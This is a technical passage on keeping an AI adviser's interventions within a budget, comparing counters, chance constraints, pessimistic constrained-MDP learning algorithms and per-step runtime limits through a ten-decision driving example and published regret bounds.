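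On one simulated science task, the large model alone used five calls and scored 77.6, while the small model alone scored 43.3. With a budget of one call, LONDI-B averaged 0.83 calls and scored 65.7. With a budget of two, it averaged 1.72 calls and scored 70.6. A budget of one call therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the small and large models' scores. The averages don't show whether every episode stayed within its budget.

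SeqRoute shows how often a counter can fail when it doesn't block further calls. Its policy chooses between a small and a large model for each turn of a conversation, with a total budget of 5,000 tokens in the main test. With the remaining budget as an input to the policy, 24.3 percent of conversations ran out of tokens, compared with 34.1 percent without it. Adding a penalty for each call cut the rate to 0.3 percent, but the policy then used the large model for only 0.1 percent of turns.

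A much simpler rule did better on both counts. It used the large model only when the remaining budget, divided by the turns left, was enough for a typical call to that model. If each small-model call uses a typical 188 tokens and each large-model call a typical 2,000, this means using the small model for the first two turns of a four-turn conversation and the large one for the last two. Only 0.1 percent of conversations ran out of budget, and the large model handled 57 percent of turns. However, on the paper's combined measure of answer quality and staying within budget, none of the methods beat using the small model throughout.

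*Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses a counter to enforce a hard cap in the reverse arrangement, where an AI asks for suggestions. Each request lowers the counter by one, and the AI can't ask once the counter reaches zero. In a simulated chase, agents with a reliable source and no cap asked about three times per round. Agents limited to one request did somewhat better than an agent that never asked, but gained less than they could have with more requests.

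### Spreading prompts over the day

The best capped policy in the ten-decision problem favours early decisions. A hard first decision always gets advice, but a hard tenth decision gets it only 20 percent of the time, because the adviser has usually run out by then. This doesn't reduce the total gain, since every hard decision is worth the same. The pattern would work poorly in a health app, which could use up its daily prompts by noon and have none left for an evening craving.

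Liao and colleagues studied how to time such prompts in *Just-in-Time but Not Too Much* (2018). The app can't know in the morning how many moments of need the day will bring. A simple way to spread an allowance is to send a prompt with this probability at each suitable moment:

prompts left ÷ expected number of suitable moments left, including this one

The app sends a prompt with probability equal to the number of prompts left divided by the number of moments it still expects, up to a maximum of one. Suppose the allowance is two and the app expects six moments. It sends a prompt at the first moment with probability 2/6. At the second, the probability is 1/5 if it has already sent one and 2/5 if it hasn't. If there are six moments, the app uses exactly two prompts and every moment has the same one-in-three chance. If there are only four, it uses 1.33 prompts on average. If there are eight,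 the last two get none. The forecast therefore affects how evenly the app spreads its prompts but can't make it exceed the cap.

In the ten-decision problem, if the first decision is hard, this rule advises on it with probability 2/3.7, or 54 percent, because 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 more hard decisions are expected to follow. The chance of advice at a hard decision stays between 49 and 54 percent throughout the episode. The adviser averages 1.57 interventions and gains 0.787, compared with 0.911 for advising on the first two hard decisions. Even spacing therefore reduces the gain by about 0.12. That may be worthwhile if prompts lose their effect when given close together, or if researchers want to learn how well prompts work at different times of day.

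### Allowing a small chance of overspending

Some users would accept a third piece of advice now and then. A *chance constraint* allows this by limiting the probability that an episode exceeds the budget. Kim and Jang apply one to a fixed list of strategies. For each strategy, they estimate the average outcome and the distribution of the total cost. They choose the strategy with the best average outcome among those that exceed the budget no more often than the user will tolerate.

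They tested this in a simulation of sepsis treatment with 21 strategies and a budget of 12 treatments per patient. A rule that looked only at average cost chose strategies that exceeded the budget for 42.7 percent of patients. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the chance constraint reduced this to 12.6 percent, but at a high price in survival:

| Tolerated chance of exceeding the budget | Survival lost, in percentage points |
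|---|---|
| 2% | 46.4 |
| 10% | 36.4 |
| 20% | 26.6 |
| 30% | 16.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 |

The loss is measured against the best strategy whose average cost is within the budget. Part of it may come from the list of strategies, which Kim and Jang produced by planning with different penalties per treatment. The choices therefore depend on the patient's condition and not on how many treatments the patient has already had. Lowering the rate of advice in the ten-decision problem also ignored the count, and it lost more than half the gain, while a counter lost only 7 percent. Strategies that depended on the count might have done better here too.

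Unlike a counter, a chance constraint also depends on good estimates. Kim and Jang compared 17 notification policies using data from 349 participants in a trial of Drink Less, an app for people who want to drink less alcohol. The trial randomized whether each participant got a notification each day. With a sample of that size, a policy that appears to exceed its budget no more than 20 percent of the time could really do so up to about 30 percent of the time, at 95 percent confidence.

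A chance constraint also doesn't limit how far an episode goes over. In the ten-decision problem, an adviser could advise on all ten decisions on a random 5 percent of trips and keep to two on the rest. It would gain 0.993 and still meet a 5 percent chance constraint. Kim and Jang suggest limiting the average cost of the worst cases when the harm grows with the size of the excess, as it probably does with interruptions.

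A designer can also limit the excess with a second, higher cap. If the adviser were allowed up to four interventions on 5 percent of trips and up to two on the others, it would gain 0.958, and no driver would hear more than four on a trip. Choosing the four-intervention trips by the weather forecast would do more good than choosing them at random and would be easier to explain to the driver.

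## Keeping within the budget while still learning

A driver who doesn't need a hard cap may still want the assistant to average no more than two interventions per trip from the first week, while it is still learning. The policy used on each trip must then have an expected number of interventions of at most two. The assistant can only estimate that number while it learns, so it has to leave a margin for error.

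### Leaving a margin

The simplest safeguard is to plan for a slightly smaller budget. Corollary 1 guarantees that, after enough exploration, a policy planned for budget D averages at most D + ε interventions. A designer who plans for D − ε therefore gets a policy that averages at most D.

The smaller budget costs some reward, but the cost has a simple limit. Let G be the gain from advice under budget D, meaning the best expected reward within the budget minus the expected reward with no advice. Suppose the assistant draws lots before each trip, follows the best policy for D with probability 1 − ε/D, and otherwise stays silent. It averages at most D − ε interventions and keeps a share 1 − ε/D of the gain. The best policy for a budget of D − ε must do at least as well, so:

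lost value ≤ (ε/D) × G

The best achievable reward is a *concave* function of D, meaning that each additional unit of the budget adds no more than the one before. In the ten-decision problem with D = 2, G is 1.0, so a margin of 0.2 reduces the reward by at most 0.1. The reduction is exactly 0.1, because each intervention the margin removes would have gained 0.5. With D = 4, the same margin would reduce the reward by only 0.02, because the last interventions go to easy decisions.

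A fixed margin suits an assistant that finishes exploring before it plans. If the assistant advises people while it is still learning, its errors start large and get smaller, so the margin should shrink with them.

### Planning for the highest plausible count

*Pessimistic learning* sets the margin from the data. Before each trip, the system goes through four steps:

1. It estimates how much advice each policy would give on average.
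2. It adds a confidence term, which is larger where there is less data, so that the total is very likely to be at least the true average.
3. Among the policies whose upper estimate is within D, it chooses the one with the most promising reward.
4. If no policy qualifies, it falls back on one already known to be within the budget.

This reverses the optimistic planning that caused overspending earlier.

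Suppose the assistant in the ten-decision problem knows what advice is worth but not how many decisions are hard. It has seen 30 percent hard decisions so far, which happens to be correct, and it plans for a share two standard errors higher:

| Trips observed | Share of hard decisions it plans for | Hard decisions that get advice | True average per trip | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.2% | 51% | 1.53 | 0.77 |
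| 100 | 32.9% | 61% | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 30.9% | 65% | 1.94 | 0.97 |

The policy exceeds the expected budget only if the observed share is more than two standard errors below the true share, which happens about 2 percent of the time. Published methods use much wider confidence terms because their guarantees must hold for every state, action and episode at once.

Chance still affects individual trips. With the policy in the first row, 19 percent of trips have more than two interventions.

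*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) combines high estimates of the cost with high estimates of the reward. The high reward estimates lead the system to try unfamiliar recommendations, but only as far as the high cost estimates allow. If its reward estimates were low too, the system would have little reason to try a recommendation it had no data on.

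### Silence as the safe starting policy

The fallback in step 4 is often hard to supply. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) tests a system that chooses between controllers for a quadrotor and must keep the quadrotor's average overshoot below a limit. Even if the system always picks the controller with the smallest expected overshoot, the average is about 0.44 cm, so a limit of 0.4 cm would be impossible to meet and a limit of 0.5 cm would leave only about 0.06 cm to spare.

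An adviser doesn't have this problem, because a policy of always deferring uses no advice, whatever the road network or driver. The *slack*, the limit minus the amount of advice the safe policy is expected to use, is therefore the whole budget D, which is the most it can be.

The assistant can learn about the driver's adherence only by giving advice. If it advises with probability D/H at each decision, or 20 percent in the ten-decision problem, it makes exactly D interventions on average, whatever the driver does. It can therefore start testing its advice on the first trip.

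Silence also lets the assistant try a promising policy before it knows that the policy is within the budget. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a rule that chooses at random, before each episode, between a safe policy and a candidate. If the safe policy is silence and the candidate's upper estimate is w, with w above D, the rule reduces to:

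probability of using the candidate = D/w

Suppose the candidate averages three interventions per trip, but the upper estimate from the data is five. With D = 2, the assistant uses the candidate on 40 percent of trips and averages 1.2 interventions per trip overall. As the upper estimate falls towards three, the share of trips rises towards two-thirds.

Zuo and Stradi describe such a system as satisfying its constraints in every episode, which is true of the expected number of interventions before the draw. The driver gets no advice on 60 percent of trips and an average of three interventions on the rest.

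### What four methods guarantee

The guarantees use *regret*, which is the total expected reward a system loses over K episodes compared with always using the best policy within the limit. If regret grows in proportion to √K, the average loss per episode halves whenever the number of episodes quadruples.

Liu and colleagues present two methods for tasks with unknown rewards, costs and transition probabilities. The first, OptPess-LP, starts with a safe policy and its expected cost. It uses that policy until the upper estimate of the policy's own cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. After that, it solves a linear program before each episode to find the most promising policy whose upper estimate is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, all K policies meet the limit in expectation, so the positive-part total is zero. For large K, its regret grows as:

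H³ × √(S³AK) / slack

S is the number of states and A the number of actions, including deferring. With silence as the safe policy, the slack is D.

Their second method, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires only the expected cost of some safe policy, not the policy itself. It adjusts a penalty and adds a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes. Its regret grows at the same rate as the first method's, but its violation guarantee is weaker. It can exceed the limit in early episodes, and the guarantee only keeps the total violation, with episodes under the limit offsetting those over it, below a constant that doesn't depend on K. That constant can be enormous. With the printed formula and δ = 0.1, the margin in the ten-decision problem would be larger than the whole budget of two for the first 29 million trips.

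DOPE, by Bura and colleagues, also starts from a safe policy with a known expected cost. It uses high estimates of the cost, but optimistic estimates of the transition probabilities as well as the reward. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy it uses during learning meets the limit in expectation. Its regret grows as H³S√(AK)/slack, which is lower than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S.

For its proof to hold, DOPE must use only the safe policy for an initial period whose length grows as S²AH⁴/slack². Halving an advice budget would make that period four times as long.

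In the streaming simulation described earlier, Bura and colleagues started both OptPess-LP and DOPE with a policy that used the fast service once per episode on average, against a limit of five. Both stayed within the limit in expectation, but DOPE's losses began to level off during the test, while OptPess-LP explored so little that its losses were still growing steadily. Less cautious starting policies reduced DOPE's losses slightly. Silence is the most cautious start possible, so an adviser that starts silent may lose some reward early on.

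*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) presents Triple-Q, which needs neither a safe policy nor the size of the slack. It learns the value of each action directly, without estimating transition probabilities. It keeps a running estimate of how far past interventions have exceeded the budget, including a small margin, and uses it to set the penalty for intervening. The paper's constraint is a minimum, but an advice budget can be written as a minimum number of deferrals. For example, a limit of two interventions in ten decisions means at least eight deferrals.

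Triple-Q's regret grows as H⁴√(SA) × K^0.8/slack, so halving the average loss takes 32 times as many episodes. Wei and colleagues prove that the violation is zero, but they measure it as the signed total over all K episodes, so the assistant could still give too much advice early and make up for it later. The proof also requires a very large K. For the ten-decision problem, the condition as printed requires more than 10⁵⁰ trips.

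### Why small budgets are harder

All of these regret bounds have the slack in the denominator, so halving D at least doubles them. The best policy usually uses the whole budget, so its upper estimate stays above D, and the system can't choose it, until there is a lot of data. Liu and colleagues compensate by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar actions, and this bonus grows as the slack shrinks.

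Zuo and Stradi prove that some of this loss is unavoidable in general. In their setting, rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. Let d be the slack of the policy the system starts with, and ρ the largest slack of any policy. In the worst case, any method that meets the limits in every episode has regret of at least order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ). Their algorithm, MA-OPS, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors by first searching for a safer policy than the one it started with. That search wouldn't help an adviser that starts with silence, because no policy gives less advice. Its d and ρ both equal D, so the rate becomes √K/D + 1/D².

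This lower bound applies when the system has to learn how much of the budget each action uses. An advice budget may be easier, because each intervention is known to use one unit. In the ten-decision problem, planning from ten trips of data reduces the gain by 23 percent whether D is two or one, because a policy that advises half as often also has half the uncertainty about its number of interventions.

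General-purpose methods don't take advantage of this, because they add a confidence term for every action in every state, including deferring. With OptPess-LP's published constants, deferring would at first appear to use far more than the whole budget. In the ten-decision problem, with δ = 0.1 and ten million planned trips, the assistant would give no advice for about the first two million trips.

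A designer could avoid most of this delay by fixing the count at one for advising and zero for deferring, then finding each policy's highest total under any plausible transition probabilities. A policy that never advises would then have an upper estimate of zero. The safety argument would still hold, but the regret bounds would need new proofs.

### Counting only the overspending

For years, the guarantees for methods that adjust a penalty covered only signed totals, in which episodes under the budget cancel out episodes over it. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues proved that one such method keeps both regret and the positive-part total to the order of √K. But Müller and colleagues acknowledge in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the method is not as computationally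 efficient as they wanted.

The 2024 paper's own method is efficient, but its positive-part bound on violations grows as K^0.93, where K is the number of episodes. At that rate, halving the average violation could take about 20,000 times as many episodes. The method did better than this in simulation after the researchers tuned its settings by experiment.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, brought the rate for an efficient method down to √K. Their penalty is zero if a low estimate of the policy's budget use is within the limit, and (H + 1)/ρ otherwise. For an adviser, ρ equals D, so the penalty in the ten-decision problem would be either zero or 5.5 per intervention. The higher penalty is 11 times what advice gains on a hard decision. The policy changes gradually, so it doesn't have to jump between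 constant advice and silence each time the penalty switches.

A low total violation doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) prove results for both in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Their method, FlexDOME, combines a shrinking margin with regularisation that stops the penalty weight and the policy from oscillating. Apart from logarithmic factors, its positive-part total violation stays constant however long it learns, and its final policy approaches the best one within the limit.

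Earlier price-adjusting methods with margins, including OptPess-PrimalDual, need the margins to cover only the total error across episodes, while FlexDOME's margin has to cover the likely error in each episode. Suppose estimation error adds 0.4 interventions per trip at first and 0.1 later. A constant margin of 0.2 could cover the total error over enough trips, but the early trips would be 0.2 over budget in expectation. A margin that falls from 0.4 to 0.1 with the error keeps every trip within budget.

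This caution slows learning. FlexDOME's regret grows as K^(5/6), so halving the average loss takes 64 times as many episodes. A method whose regret grows as √K would need four times as many.

*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) prevents offsetting in another way. One version of its algorithm sets the penalty using a running total of only the estimated excess over the limit, so an episode below the limit can't cancel an earlier one above it.

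The table shows how the main guarantees grow with the number of episodes, leaving out logarithms and the size of the task:

| Method | Source | What it limits | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | Liu and colleagues | Expected cost in every episode | Zero | √K |
| DOPE | Bura and colleagues | Expected cost in every episode | Zero | √K |
| MA-OPS | Zuo and Stradi | Expected cost in every episode | Zero | √K |
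| OptPess-PrimalDual | Liu and colleagues | Signed total | Constant | √K |
| Triple-Q | Wei and colleagues | Signed total | Zero for very large K | K^0.8 |
| Regularised price adjustment | Müller and colleagues | Positive-part total | K^0.93 | K^0.93 |
| Two-value price | Stradi and colleagues | Positive-part total | √K | √K |
| FlexDOME | Zuo and colleagues | Positive-part total | Constant | K^(5/6) |

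The methods in the first three rows suit an advice budget best, because they keep the expected amount of advice within the limit and the safe policy they need is simply to give no advice. All of these guarantees hold with high probability, not certainty. Once the first two methods start exploring, they must solve a large linear program before each episode, which would be slow for a detailed road network.

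### Turning the budget into a limit at each step

Another approach leaves the learned policy alone and checks each action just before it happens. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to an AI driver in simulated traffic. Each action has a safety cost based on how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road. The system allows an action only if its cost is no higher than:

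remaining budget ÷ (remaining steps + a small constant)

The limit is even lower in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If an action exceeds the limit, the system replaces it with a safer one. Across four driving tasks, this reduced the average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 percent without retraining the driver.

The rule works poorly for advice because each intervention uses a whole unit of the budget. With a budget of two and ten decisions left, the limit is at most 0.2, so the system would block all advice until the tenth decision, when the limit first rises above one. The driver would get at most one piece of advice per trip, for an expected gain of 0.22. Without the small constant, the system could also allow advice at the ninth decision, and the gain would be 0.44. A counter with a well-planned policy gains 0.929 under the same cap.

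The rule makes more sense when interventions can use small amounts of the budget over many steps. A designer could use it if interventions ranged from a faint icon that uses 0.05 units of the budget to a spoken warning that uses 1, although the warning would still be available only near the end of the trip.

### Using these methods with people

None of these papers tests its method on advice to people. The experiments use tasks such as small artificial problems, simulated vehicles and a simulated streaming service. Chen and colleagues study advice, but with simulated players and an exploration phase that ignores the budget. Using pessimistic learning for an advice budget is therefore an extrapolation from the theory. Silence still works as a safe policy, but the confidence terms are valid only if the driver and the roads stay the same while the assistant learns.

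That assumption becomes more important as the margin shrinks. In the earlier winter weather example, the share of hard decisions rises from 30 to 40 percent. A policy learned from ten summer trips is so cautious that it would average 2.04 interventions per winter trip, barely over the budget. A policy learned from 1,000 summer trips would average 2.59, because the extra data has removed the margin that would have protected the driver from the change.

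A designer who expects such changes could set a minimum margin that doesn't shrink. To stay within two interventions on average in winter, the assistant would have to advise on only half of the hard decisions all year, which would reduce the expected gain in summer from 1.0 to 0.75.
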